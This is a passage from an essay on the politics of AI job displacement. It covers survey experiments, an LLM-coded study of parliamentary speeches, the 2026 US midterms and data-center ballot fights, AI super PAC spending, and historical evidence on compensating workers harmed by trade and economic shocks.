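In the British experiment by Haslberger and colleagues, using AI made people warmer toward both the technology and social policy. The experiment took place in July 2023, when few workplaces had adopted generative AI. The researchers recruited people with ChatGPT accounts and asked about half of them to use ChatGPT for three tasks: improving an email about a dispute at work, judging two opposing arguments and answering questions about a difficult text. The others had to do the same tasks without it.

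People who used ChatGPT were 5 to 8 points more likely to see AI as good for themselves and in general, and 7 to 10 points less likely to call it a serious threat or want the government to limit it. They also placed themselves further to the left. Their support for government retraining rose more than their support for any other social policy in the survey.

The researchers suggest that people who found the tool useful expected to benefit from it but realized that others might lose their jobs through no fault of their own. They think there may be a period when people who expect to gain from AI would support help for those who lose out. This is in some tension with Lall's finding that exposed workers who expect gains want less redistribution. People may feel more concern for others just after a survey has drawn attention to the problem. ChatGPT in 2023 was also far less capable than today's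 systems, so it may have seemed less of a threat.

The average also combines opposite reactions. Using ChatGPT raised men's support for unemployment benefits by about 0.3 points on a five-point scale and lowered women's by about the same amount. People without a degree adopted more generous views, closing the gap with graduates. The researchers regard this as tentative, but it is the opposite of polarization.

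What people want from government also depends on how employers use AI. *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (Sacchi and Buzzelli, 2026) reports a 2024–2025 survey of 24,493 people in 11 countries. A majority in every country wanted an independent authority to regulate generative AI, from about 60% in Italy and South Korea to more than 80% in Britain. Respondents were also given descriptions of different consequences of workplace AI and asked how strictly governments should regulate it.

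Demand for strict rules was highest when AI cost jobs without raising firms' profits, and it fell sharply when AI also created new jobs. Voters seem to have judged whether the job losses achieved anything. If they had only resented employers for getting rich at workers' expense, they should have wanted stricter rules when layoffs were profitable than when they were not. People on the left wanted stricter rules than people on the right, but the effect on jobs changed opinions across the political spectrum, and radical-right voters responded to it as much as anyone.

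## Have parties and elections made AI a fight over distribution?

Although many voters want governments to regulate AI, politicians in most parliaments have talked mainly about promoting it and hardly at all about helping people who lose work to it. In the November 2026 US midterm elections, the loudest argument was about data centers and the burden they place on people who live nearby.

### What politicians in 33 countries propose

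For *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Juliana Chueri and Petter Törnberg collected 1,514,950 speeches given in 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. The countries include Argentina, Japan, Kenya, the United States and most of Western Europe. The speeches come from lower-house debates and exclude procedural remarks.

The researchers searched the speeches for words related to AI and automation in each language, which produced 19,411 candidates. They then used a language model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, to identify the 5,317 that connected AI to work, and to record whether the speaker described AI as a threat or an opportunity for workers and what the speaker wanted done. They withheld the speaker's party from the model so that the party's reputation would not influence the results. On whether a speech was about AI and work, the model's classification matched a human coder's in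 97.8% of 538 speeches. In a set of 190 deliberately difficult speeches, it matched another coder's in 85.8%.

Speeches about AI and work are still rare, though they rose from about 0.2% of all speeches in 2023 to just under 0.6% in early 2026, or roughly one in 175. The table shows each type of response as a share of all responses speakers mentioned, along with the most common topic within each type.

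| Response | Share | Examples | Most common topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enablement and investment | 55.2% | Support for firms that adopt AI, infrastructure, national AI strategies | Growth and national investment (39.1%) |
| Regulation and restriction | 21.8% | A say for workers, limits on surveillance, moratoria, robot taxes | Copyright, creative work and the media (36.1%) |
| Training | 20.6% | Retraining, lifelong learning, AI literacy | Retraining employees (45.6%) |
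| Compensation | 2.3% | Unemployment insurance, shorter working hours, basic income | Income support (64.0%) |

Politicians mentioned compensation only 125 times in more than three years of debate, although lost jobs and insecure incomes made up 53.1% of what they said about AI as a threat. Chueri and Törnberg suggest that too few people may have lost out to AI so far to organize a political fight over compensation.

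Some of the other responses are distributive too. Copyright rules determine whether AI companies must pay writers, musicians and newspapers. They account for about 8% of all responses (36.1% of 21.8%), more than three times the share for compensation. Public investment also sends money to some firms and regions rather than others, although its supporters usually describe it as good for the whole country. The 8% is approximate because the topics come from an automatic grouping of similar speeches, which the researchers treat as exploratory.

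### The radical right sides with adoption

All party families talk about AI and work at similar rates, but they describe it differently. The radical left called AI a threat to work in about nine in ten of the speeches where it took a clear view, and an opportunity in fewer than a third (a speech could do both). Conservatives, liberals, Christian democrats and the radical right spoke of opportunity in 80% to 86% of such speeches and of threat in about a third. Social democrats spoke of threat and opportunity about equally often.

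Proposals followed a similar pattern. The radical left mostly wanted regulation, and greens were evenly split between regulation and enablement. Every other party family favored enablement, including the social democrats, who have traditionally represented organized labor.

The radical right's support for faster AI adoption is surprising, because workers who lost out to robots in Western Europe moved toward these parties. Chueri and Törnberg think that national strength and the danger of falling behind other countries fit the radical right's usual rhetoric better than workplace rules do. Its voters may not have noticed any contradiction, because a party that blames immigrants for lost jobs does not need a policy on machines. But if people who lose work to AI vote the same way, they will help to elect politicians who want to speed up its adoption. Parties that oppose adoption would then have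 a chance to win them over.

Parties in government were more likely than opposition parties to stress opportunity and investment, even after adjustment for party family, country and year. This may be because ministers have an economy to run and a national AI strategy to defend, but the comparison cannot show that taking office changes politicians' views.

American speeches leaned strongly toward opportunity, but the sample covers only the House of Representatives and ends in April 2026, so it misses most of the midterm campaign. It also excludes Bernie Sanders, the socialist senator from Vermont, who had been warning since October 2025 that AI and automation could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs within a decade.

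### Sanders and Bannon

On September 15, 2026, Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, both spoke at the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington. Its organizer, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, had issued 33 principles in March, including one that humans must remain in charge of AI, according to NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage to promote curbs on AI* (2026). Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, drew loud applause when he called for a ban on AI systems too powerful for humans to control, as Janssen (2026) reports in *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common*. The next day, Senator Elizabeth Warren, another Democrat, backed a pause in developing advanced AI, according to Stan's *Hit the brakes* (2026).

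This alliance is about power at least as much as money. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) quotes Sanders saying that humanity's future "cannot be left in the hands of a handful of Big Tech oligarchs", and notes that his position does not fit neatly on the left-right spectrum. People who disagree about taxes and immigration can agree that a few companies should not decide humanity's future alone.

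The parties are also fighting over jobs and ownership. In May, Bernie Sanders said that the function of AI and robotics "is to replace human labor", according to Axios' *Inside the Democratic resistance on AI* (2026). In June he wrote an article titled "The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies", which is listed in his Senate office's *Press Releases*. Days later, Trump also spoke of making the public partners in AI (Fortune, 2026). By then, Bannon's War Room show had spent months attacking AI companies over lost jobs and copyright theft.

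Critics of the companies still disagree about what to do. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman close to Sanders, wants the government to hire a million people for public works and technical training, but has not joined Sanders in calling for a moratorium on data centers. Janssen found enthusiasm at the assembly for taking on the companies, but no clear way to turn it into legislation.

### Campaign money from both sides of the industry

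AI companies and their critics spent heavily on the midterms through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) puts the total at $72.3 million, with $27.9 million spent by groups that favor light regulation and $44.4 million by groups that want stronger safeguards or oppose the industry. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites a different tracker that counted $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats.

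| Network | Main funders | Aim | Results in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Anna Brockman | Light regulation under one national law that overrides state laws | Lost three competitive races and won mostly safe seats |
| Public First | Anthropic | Stronger safeguards | Most of its Democrats won and most of its Republicans lost |
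| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | AI-industry employees, teachers' unions and Democratic donors | Make AI companies' money a liability for candidates | All 10 of the candidates they opposed lost |

Much of the money supporting stronger rules also came from the AI industry. Anthropic gave $40 million to the nonprofit arm of Public First, so the contest was partly between rival companies that disagree about regulation.

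Their most expensive clash came in June, in the Democratic primary for a House seat in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had helped write a state AI law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety. In the general election, Leading the Future spent the most on Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, whom it supported with $4.8 million. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline," beat her.

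It is hard to tell how much any of this spending mattered, because Democrats gained more than 40 House seats and won control of both houses of Congress. Gage warns that most of the 10 defeated targets were Republicans in a year when many Republicans lost. Public First backed candidates in both parties who shared its aims. If voters had mainly rewarded support for AI safeguards, the Republicans it backed should have done well too, but most of them lost.

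### The votes on data centers

On November 3, residents of ten states voted on 41 local ballot measures about data centers, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects. Ohio held 21 of the votes, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). Five Ohio communities, including Granville, Piqua and Urbana, banned data centers outright, and four more banned those using over 25 megawatts.

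Residents worried about electricity and water use, noise and the loss of land. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) also cites a desire for local control. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports anger over pollution and utility costs, and notes that Black environmental organizers had been fighting such projects for years.

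These are distributive conflicts because they concern who bears the burdens of AI. But these burdens fall on people who live near data centers or share a power grid with them, not on people whose work AI can do. A data center could raise a retired couple's electricity bill without threatening anyone's job in their town, and the clerks it helps replace may live a thousand miles away. The places where AI can do the most work include Manhattan and San Francisco, while more than half of the ballot measures were in Ohio. Some local people also gain from data centers through construction work and property taxes.

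The conflicts over data centers and jobs could still become connected. Goldman Sachs told investors that temporary bans might affect about 45% of planned growth in American data center capacity, according to *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026). If the bans slowed AI itself, even those passed to protect local water supplies would help workers who want to delay job losses. They would not help those workers if companies built elsewhere.

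The type of measure also affects what residents can get. An outright ban on data centers rules out any deal, even one that would leave residents better off. One Wisconsin community instead voted to require local approval for any development costing more than $450 million, so a developer could still offer lower bills or new parks in return for votes.

Opponents' 40 wins in 41 votes overstate how united the country is, since measures tend to reach the ballot where opponents have already organized, and some were only advisory. But CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that large majorities of midterm voters nationwide opposed building data centers in their community. In an October poll, 71% of Ohioans favored a temporary statewide ban on new ones.

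### What the midterms show about AI

Some commentators went further and credited AI with deciding the midterms. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) cites exit polling in which more than half of voters ranked data centers among their main concerns. Gage cites an NBC exit poll in which 56% called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes Democratic victories partly to growing anxiety about AI.

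Hashim disagrees. He thinks AI played a role but decided people's votes only in some local races and ballot measures. *Inside AI's election news diet* (Miyazaki and Thompson, 2026) calls this an uncontroversial early verdict, but adds that the fight over data centers reshaped policy in many battleground states.

The exit polls do not contradict Hashim, because an issue can matter to someone without changing how they vote. Suppose that 56 of 100 voters call data centers a major factor, but 50 of those would have chosen the same party anyway because of prices or their opinion of Trump. Data centers would then have changed at most 6 votes. The polls also don't show which party benefited unless pollsters ask which party voters trust on the issue. NJTODAY.NEWS (2026), in *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center issue*, describes one poll that did ask, in which Democrats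 had a 21-point advantage among voters in battleground areas. The climate campaign group that published the poll had an interest in that result.

Lists of defeated candidates are also weak evidence. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) scored members of Congress on their support for AI and found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans known to have lost (87%) were "boosters". But if 87% of all House Republicans were boosters, we would expect the same result even if voters had ignored AI. Comparing boosters with skeptics in similarly competitive seats would be more informative.

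Primaries are better evidence because a national swing against Republicans cannot explain results within one party. In Michigan's August primaries, Abdul El-Sayed, who supported local and state moratoria on data centers, won the Democratic Senate nomination over Haley Stevens, who did not. Steve Carra, a Republican state legislator and fierce critic of data centers, won despite nearly $300,000 of opposing spending by groups linked to a utility company, according to Inside Climate News' *Michigan Voters Just Sent a Resounding Message About Data Centers*. In North Carolina, a man who objected to a data center near his home unseated a four-term county commissioner in the Democratic primary, according to OPB's *Data centers are expensive, unpopular* (2026). The candidates differed in other ways too, especially in the Michigan Senate race, but these results support Hashim's view that AI mattered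 most in local politics.

Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) suggest in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* that AI also influenced elections indirectly, by adding to concerns that did decide votes, such as the economy, corruption and a sense that government serves the wealthy. This is plausible, but election results alone cannot show how much AI contributed to those concerns.

### Faster than the response to Chinese imports

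Parties took up the costs of data centers much faster than they took up the losses from Chinese imports. Democrats in Congress began voting against trade agreements soon after 2000, but 2016 was the first election in which both parties' presidential nominees opposed new ones. Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill for a national data center moratorium in March 2026, less than four years after the release of ChatGPT. Unemployment was still only 4.0% in November, but by then Democrats in more than 130 federal and governors' races had run ads against technology companies or data centers, according to a Semafor report quoted in *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026).

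One reason for the difference may be that a data center needs a site and usually a permit. Its neighbors can organize against it before construction begins and vote out the commissioners who approve it. Residents of a furniture town had no such decision to vote on when imported chairs began to arrive. The party system also gave Democrats an opening. The two parties voted much alike on trade in the 1990s, but by 2026 the Trump administration had tied its economic program closely to AI, as Rouhandeh (2026) notes in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*.

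The political response has been fast on data centers but not on displaced workers. Parties have so far had few job losses to respond to and have made few proposals for compensation. With trade, too, politicians found it easier to oppose the source of the disruption than to promise money to the people it harmed.

### Left against right, or outsiders against insiders?

Data centers have become a partisan issue among American politicians. On Newsweek's scale, where 1 is an AI skeptic and 5 a booster, Republicans in Congress averaged 3.64 on data centers and Democrats 1.97. Democrats who took a hard line on data centers won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, all previously held by Republicans, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). But the parties' averages were close on AI safety, jobs and the economy, regulation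 and national security. The parties had not yet divided over job losses, the issue that would most resemble the older conflict between labor and capital.

Among voters and activists, the conflict often pits outsiders against insiders. Opposition to data centers frequently crosses party lines, and Bannon's supporters share Sanders's suspicion of AI companies. Their opponents include most of the Republican leadership and some industry-backed Democrats, such as Ritchie Torres of New York, who received more than $1 million from groups that favor AI.

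In the parliamentary speeches, left and right differ over whether to restrain AI, and opposition parties are warier of it than governing parties. The main exception outside the United States is the radical right, whose speeches resemble those of the mainstream right even though it campaigns against the establishment.

The Democrats' midterm victory could make AI a more partisan issue or divide the party. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026), the Democratic congresswoman Lori Trahan reads the midterms as a demand for rules on AI and argues that her party cannot wait until 2028 to write them. Hashim expects Congress to pass a stronger bill than the one Trahan wrote with Jay Obernolte, a Republican, though Trump would still have to sign it. If Republicans resist, AI will look more like an ordinary dispute between left and right. But Irwin and colleagues expect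 Democrats to split, because they won with a wide range of candidates who agreed on little about AI. The sharper argument might then be within the party, between members who want to make a deal with the industry and members who campaigned against it.

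## Can governments compensate the losers, and does that calm the conflict?

Politicians have said little about compensating people who lose work to AI, but governments have promised compensation for economic change before. In 1939 the economist Nicholas Kaldor pointed out that a country could tax those who gained from lower tariffs, pay those who lost, and leave nobody worse off. The United States wrote a version of that idea into law in 1962, almost forty years before the surge in Chinese imports. That surge was therefore a test of how much help people get in a rich country that has had decades to prepare.

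### How much of the lost income came back

In *The China Syndrome* (2013), Autor, Dorn and Hanson followed 722 American local labor markets from 1990 to 2007. For every extra $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker over a decade, annual wage income fell by about $549 per working-age adult, while government payments rose by about $58 per resident. Residents include children and pensioners, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. If two thirds of residents are of working age, the payments come to about $87 per working-age adult, or 16% of the lost wages.

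Most of that money came from programs that had nothing to do with trade.

| Type of payment | Extra dollars per resident, per $1,000 of imports per worker |
|---|---|
| Health benefits, mainly Medicare and Medicaid | 18.27 |
| Social Security retirement pensions | 10.00 |
| Social Security disability insurance | 8.40 |
| Income support for poor households | 7.20 |
| Education and training grants | 3.71 |
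| Unemployment insurance | 3.42 |
| Trade Adjustment Assistance | 0.23 |
| All payments, including types not listed | 57.73 |

Trade Adjustment Assistance, the federal program for people who lose their jobs to imports, supplied less than half a percent of the increase in benefits. Several of these estimates are imprecise, but the program was too small for that to matter. In 2007 it paid out about $2 per American, compared with about $2,500 for Medicare and Medicaid. Health benefits, the largest part of the increase, go to doctors and hospitals, so they do not help a former factory worker pay the mortgage.

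About one in ten of the people who lost work because of imports went onto disability insurance. Applicants have to show that they cannot hold a job, so the payment gives them a reason to stay out of work. *On the Persistence of the China Shock* found that through 2019 the extra payments still came mostly from Social Security and Medicare, and income support for poor households barely responded to the shock. Even with the extra payments included, income per person grew about 1.8 percentage points less between 2000 and 2019 in an area more exposed to imports than in a less exposed one.

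Paying more would have had its own cost, because taxes discourage some work and investment. Autor and colleagues used a standard estimate that the economy loses about 40 cents for each dollar the government raises in taxes.

### Sixty years of Trade Adjustment Assistance

In 1954, David McDonald, the president of the steelworkers' union, proposed aid for workers who lost their jobs to trade. He was a member of a commission set up by President Eisenhower, which rejected the idea by 16 votes to 1. John F. Kennedy took it up as a senator and made it law as president in 1962, alongside tariff cuts. *Trade Adjustment Assistance Under the U.S. Trade Act of 1974* (1980) lists the program's goals as easing workers' transition, compensating them for injury and helping to "bleed political pressure for protectionism".

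Trade adjustment assistance was generous on paper. Together with unemployment insurance, it could replace up to 75% of a worker's old wage for a year, with another 26 weeks for people in training. But workers had to show that imports resulting from a trade agreement were the major cause of their job loss. Leibenluft (2026) reports in *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* that the government received 26 applications in the first six years and approved none. Congress had tightened the wording during negotiations, the commission in charge interpreted it even more strictly, and the White House gave the program little attention.

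Congress loosened the rules in 1974, and the government certified 1.3 million workers between 1975 and 1981, nearly 700,000 of them in 1980. The Reagan administration then cut payments and tightened approvals. The approval rate dropped from 81% in 1980 to below 15% in the next two years, and applications fell so far that one expert suspected many workers thought the program had ended.

The most ambitious version of Trade Adjustment Assistance, the US program for workers who lose their jobs to foreign trade, came in 2009, after much of the damage from Chinese imports. It covered service workers for the first time and paid people in training for up to two and a half years. Workers over 50 who took a lower-paid job could get up to $10,000 toward the difference. About 280,000 workers qualified in the 2010 fiscal year, the most since 1980, although the recession also raised the number. Congress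 let the program lapse in 2022, and it now serves only people approved before then. The second Trump administration has proposed closing it permanently.

Leibenluft argues that policymakers should stop treating help for workers as a bargaining chip. The program's history supports this, since it grew mainly when presidents needed votes for a trade bill and shrank when they did not. Its size tracked trade politics more closely than job losses. Because the program needed regular renewal, relying on trade politics was a poor way to sustain it in an increasingly polarized Congress.

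### What the retraining achieved

It is hard to tell whether retraining works because people who sign up for it may be more ambitious or more desperate than those who do not. To isolate the program's effect, Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, compared similar groups of workers from the same industry whose applications went to different Labor Department investigators. Some investigators approved far more cases than others, so the groups' chances of getting help could differ solely because of who handled their case.

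Hyman tracked about 300,000 workers. Those who retrained gave up roughly $10,000 in earnings while they studied, but ten years later they had earned about $50,000 more in total than comparable workers who had not retrained. A third of the gain came from higher wages and the rest from working more. In the places with the highest unemployment, people in the retraining program were about 20 percentage points more likely to move to another local labor market and 28 points more likely to change industry. Economists once assumed displaced workers would move and change industry without help.

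By the tenth year, however, people who had retrained earned no more per year than those who had not. Hyman suspects the skills went out of date, since 62% of the courses led to vocational qualifications that take less time than a typical community college degree. The gains faded only in states where training was short.

The aid was expensive, at about $10,000 a year for two years of training and $15,000 a year in extended unemployment benefits. Hyman estimates that the program returned between 0% and 9.1% a year on its cost, and considers this a low estimate because some approved workers never enrolled.

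A 2012 evaluation by the research firm Mathematica was much less favorable, finding that the program did little to get people into work or education. It compared participants with similar people who had claimed only ordinary unemployment insurance, a method that cannot rule out hidden differences between the groups. The participants had lost their jobs in 2005 and 2006, so many finished their courses during the worst recession in decades. That timing helps explain why the two results differ, and it also shows a limit of retraining, which cannot do much for people when few employers are hiring.

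Hyman's evidence suggests that the program worked reasonably well for the people it reached, but its main failing during the China shock was that it reached so few people.

### Does aid change votes?

Some evidence suggests that aid to workers who lose their jobs can ease political pressure. Yotam Margalit, in *Costly Jobs* (2011), used data on individual American workplaces to separate jobs lost to foreign competition from jobs lost for other reasons. Voters punished the president's party more for jobs lost to foreign competition, especially when a company had moved the work abroad. Between 2000 and 2004, the punishment was milder in places where the government had certified more of the affected workers for Trade Adjustment Assistance. This result is only suggestive, because places with many certifications may have differed in other ways, such as having stronger unions to help with the paperwork.

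Taking aid away seems to intensify political conflict. From 2010 the British government cut benefits for people of working age, which cost the average working-age adult less than £200 a year in the City of London and more than £900 in Blackpool, a declining seaside resort. Thiemo Fetzer, in *Did Austerity Cause Brexit?* (2019), found that support for the UK Independence Party, which campaigned to leave the European Union, rose more in the places and among the people that lost most. Fetzer calculated that Remain could have won the 2016 referendum without the cuts. This is less certain than the link between the cuts and the party's growth, because it relies on converting support for a party into referendum votes. Blackpool had also been struggling long before 2010, and the cuts may have turned old grievances into votes, as Fetzer argues.

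In *Did State Responses to Automation Matter for Voters?* (2019), however, Jane Gingrich found that people exposed to automation turned toward right-wing populists even in countries with generous welfare states. *What is Work For?* treats this as a puzzle, because if lost income drives people to populists, replacing the income should bring them back.

These findings are compatible, partly because they concern different votes. Margalit measured whether people blamed a sitting president, whose main opponent in 2004 was a mainstream Democrat. Gingrich looked at support for parties that promise to restore a lost way of life, which an unemployment check does not do. A worker who received help might forgive the president and still resent the loss of a skilled trade.

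The two kinds of aid also went to different people. Trade Adjustment Assistance went to workers who had just lost a job, and was explicitly for losses caused by trade. A generous welfare state helps anyone who qualifies, but many people drawn to the radical right still have jobs and so have nothing to claim. Gallego and Kurer warn that workers may blame trade or immigration for harm that technology caused. Those workers might not see compensation for automation as an answer to their problem.

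Losing something also hurts in a way that never having had it does not, and Leibenluft gives this as a reason to treat displaced workers differently from people who were always poor. Losing benefits may hurt in the same way. Fetzer studied people who had planned their lives around payments that then stopped. Their anger does not imply that a new payment of the same size would have produced as much gratitude.

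Even a welfare state that does calm voters could look ineffective in a comparison like Gingrich's. Suppose that with meager benefits, 20% of workers exposed to automation and 10% of other people vote for a radical-right party. Generous benefits make everybody feel safer and lower both figures by 4 points, to 16% and 6%. The party loses a good part of its support, but the gap between the two groups is still 10 points, so researchers who test whether generous benefits narrow the gap would find no effect.

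What the money buys may matter as much as the amount. Crescenzi, Di Cataldo and Giua (2020), in *It's Not About the Money*, compared British areas on either side of the boundary that decided which regions got the most European Union development aid. The aid reduced the vote to leave the EU only where local job prospects had also improved.

The evidence that spending cuts increase support for populists is stronger than the evidence that extra spending reduces it. Dismantling a safety net during a period of job losses would therefore be risky for a government, but there is less reason to expect that higher payments alone would win back voters who have already turned to populists.

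### What a paycheck does not cover

Julian Jacobs, a researcher at Oxford and Google DeepMind, proposes that work gives people things that transfers cannot. The argument in *What is Work For?* starts from a simple formula for the guaranteed income that would persuade someone to quit:

**Income needed to quit = current pay + (non-money value of the job − non-money value of life without it) ÷ value of an extra dollar**

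Suppose a nurse earns $50,000 a year and values the job's purpose and companionship at another $12,000. She expects that volunteering and seeing more of her friends would be worth $7,000 a year to her if she quit. She would need $55,000 to leave, so a program that replaced her entire wage would still leave her $5,000 worse off. A colleague who dislikes the job might leave for $35,000.

Jacobs then asked 7,106 workers in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India whether they would leave their job for a guaranteed income with the same benefits. The offers began at 60% of current pay and rose in steps to 120%.

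| Offer, as a share of current pay | Workers who would quit |
|---|---|
| 80% | just over half |
| 90% | about 65% |
| 100% | about 75% |
| 120% | 80% |

One worker in five would stay in their job even for 120% of their pay. The share was 21% among low-income workers and 22% among high-income ones, so attachment to work is not limited to people with interesting careers. It varied more with what people wanted from their job, with 23% of those who cared most about purpose refusing every offer, compared with 14% of those who worked mainly for the money. In India 29% refused, but the online sample there consisted mostly of educated city dwellers. Danes, who have one of the world's most generous safety nets, refused as often as Americans.

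But the same figures also imply that most workers would value a reliable income more than their job. Three quarters would give up their job for their full pay, and more than half would do so for 80% of it. By Jacobs's formula, someone who accepts 80% values the job's non-wage benefits less than the benefits of not working. No existing program offers anything close to such an income. When it began, Trade Adjustment Assistance paid at most 75%, for a limited time, to people who could prove they qualified.

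Friends may envy someone who chooses to quit on full pay, but someone whose employer replaces them with software may feel discarded even on the same income. The survey therefore probably understates how much status people lose when they have no choice.

Workers who cared most about status would have quit for the least money, and 55% of them said they would then start a business or look for other paid work if a basic income supported them. Among people who worked mainly for pay, 79% would choose rest, hobbies or travel. Compensation would help the status seekers mainly as a way into a new position, which suggests that they would also want loans, training or introductions.

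In the survey, workers who thought AI would probably replace them were no more likely than others to intend to vote for a right-wing or populist party, whatever they valued about work. But most of them had not lost anything yet, so the survey does not settle whether losing purpose or status makes people vote for populists. Lost status remains a plausible but untested explanation for Gingrich's result.

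### Why a town runs short of money when it needs it most

Compensation also depends on governments' capacity to provide it, and a concentrated shock damages the finances of local governments in the places it hits. American towns and counties raise much of their revenue from property and sales taxes. When a factory closes, its former workers spend less and some try to sell their homes, so shop sales, house prices and tax revenue fall. The town still owes the same debt and pension payments, while more of its residents need help.

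Suppose a town has $1 billion of taxable property and a 1% property tax, which raises $10 million. Sales taxes bring in another $4 million. Debts and pensions take $4 million, leaving $10 million for schools, police and other services. If property values and taxable sales both fall by 10%, revenue drops to $12.6 million. The town still owes $4 million for debts and pensions, so it has only $8.6 million left for services, a 14% cut.

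If the town spends a fifth of its service budget on 1,000 poor residents, each gets $2,000 of help before the closure. Afterward, 1,250 poor residents share $1.72 million, or about $1,380 each, 31% less. The town could restore its old revenue by raising the property tax rate to about 1.16%, but a higher rate makes the town less attractive to buyers and employers, which pushes house prices down again.

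Leo Feler and Mine Senses documented this squeeze in *Trade Shocks and the Provision of Local Public Goods* (2017). In places that faced more Chinese competition, house values and property tax revenue fell relative to other places, while demand for schooling, policing and welfare grew faster. State governments could do little to even things out when the rest of the state suffered the same shock.

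People's decisions about moving make the problem worse. *On the Persistence of the China Shock* notes that cheap housing encourages renters to stay and that owners may find it hard to sell. Falling house prices also leave owners with less to borrow against to start a business. In areas with few graduates, hardly anyone left, and total employment fell by more than the number of lost factory jobs. In areas with many graduates, the working-age population shrank by about 9% for each extra point of import penetration, so those areas lost taxpayers instead.

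A national government can break this cycle because it taxes places that are doing well and can borrow when towns cannot. In a Brookings interview about *On the Persistence of the China Shock*, Hanson suggested higher unemployment benefits or larger tax credits for low earners in labor markets hit by a shock. He also favored training designed for the region. These measures all rely on a national government with money and competent staff.

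### What populist governments do to the machinery

If uncompensated losses bring populists to power, those leaders may make the state better or worse at helping people. Funke, Schularick and Trebesch (2023), in *Populist Leaders and the Economy*, identified 51 populist presidents and prime ministers between 1900 and 2020. They compared each country with a weighted mix of other countries whose economies had followed nearly the same path until the populist took office. Fifteen years later, income per person was about 10% lower than in the comparison mix.

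A 10% shortfall after fifteen years is equivalent to a country growing by about 1.3% a year instead of 2%. Funke and colleagues also found that economies became less open and less stable, and that checks on the leader's power weakened.

The comparison accounts for a country's growth before the election, but not for everything that led voters to choose a populist. Some of these countries may have been heading for trouble that the figures did not yet show. The average also combines left-wing and right-wing leaders from very different countries.

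Evidence from Italian towns avoids some of these problems. In *A Costly Commitment* (2024), Bellodi, Morelli and Vannoni studied more than 8,000 municipalities over more than 20 years and compared towns where a populist narrowly won the mayor's office with towns where one narrowly lost. As in close US House races, later differences probably come from who won. Towns with populist mayors ran up more debt, and more of their contracts went over budget. More of their senior officials left, mostly because the mayor's administration forced them out, and the share of staff with postgraduate degrees fell.

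Bellodi and colleagues attribute this to the kind of promises populists make. Voters who distrust politicians prefer simple commitments they can check, such as a fixed pension age. Mayors who make such promises try to keep them whatever they cost, and officials who say there is no money become obstacles.

A vicious circle is therefore possible, in which a shock cuts a government's revenue, people who get little help lose trust in it, and they elect leaders who drive out the officials capable of running a better program. But the evidence for each step comes from a different country and period, and the evidence for the last step comes from Italian mayors, who do not run national welfare systems.

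### When conflict built the welfare state

In some more hopeful historical cases, conflict over who gets what forced governments to become more capable. In 1830, English farm workers who could not vote frightened voters by smashing threshing machines. Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization under the Threat of Revolution*, counted the riots within ten kilometers of each English constituency and found that voters who had seen riots nearby were more likely to elect supporters of parliamentary reform in 1831. Parliament widened the vote the following year.

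In 1833, after a long campaign against child labor, Parliament passed a Factory Act that banned most textile mills from employing children under nine and limited the hours of older ones. Earlier laws had set limits too but relied on local magistrates to enforce them. The 1833 act created only four national inspectors, but they gave the government its own information about what went on inside the mills. Later acts expanded their work.

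Germany's chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, hoped to draw workers away from socialism. He banned socialist organizations in 1878 and introduced compulsory health insurance in 1883, accident insurance in 1884 and pensions in 1889. These measures did not calm the conflict. The Social Democrats' share of the vote rose from about 6% in 1881 to almost 20% in 1890, the largest share of any party. Industrial growth was also creating more potential socialists, so the insurance may have slowed the party's rise without stopping it. The insurance system lasted, and other countries copied it.

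The American New Deal followed a similar course. By 1933 about a quarter of American workers had no job, and politicians such as Huey Long of Louisiana were winning followers with plans to confiscate large fortunes. The Social Security Act of 1935 created federal pensions and a national framework for unemployment insurance. Federal spending rose from about 3% of national output in 1930 to about 10% in 1939, and the new pension agency registered more than 30 million people in roughly its first year. The act left out farm and domestic workers, who included most Black workers in the South, because they lacked the political power to demand coverage.

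Most of the help that reached towns hit by Chinese imports came through the Social Security Act and its later amendments, which added disability insurance, Medicare and Medicaid. Displaced furniture workers in the 2000s therefore got far more help from laws that grew out of a 1930s fight over distribution than from the program Congress designed for them.

These cases are all successes, so they make conflict look more productive than it is. Germany introduced national unemployment insurance in 1927, and the Depression soon drained the fund. In March 1930 the last government with a secure majority in parliament collapsed because its parties could not agree on whether employers and workers should pay more into the fund. Its successors raised taxes and cut spending. Galofré-Vilà, Meissner and colleagues (2021), in *Austerity and the Rise of the Nazi Party*, found that the Nazis won a larger share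 of the vote in the districts that suffered most from those measures.

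## What changes if displacement by AI is fast and broad?

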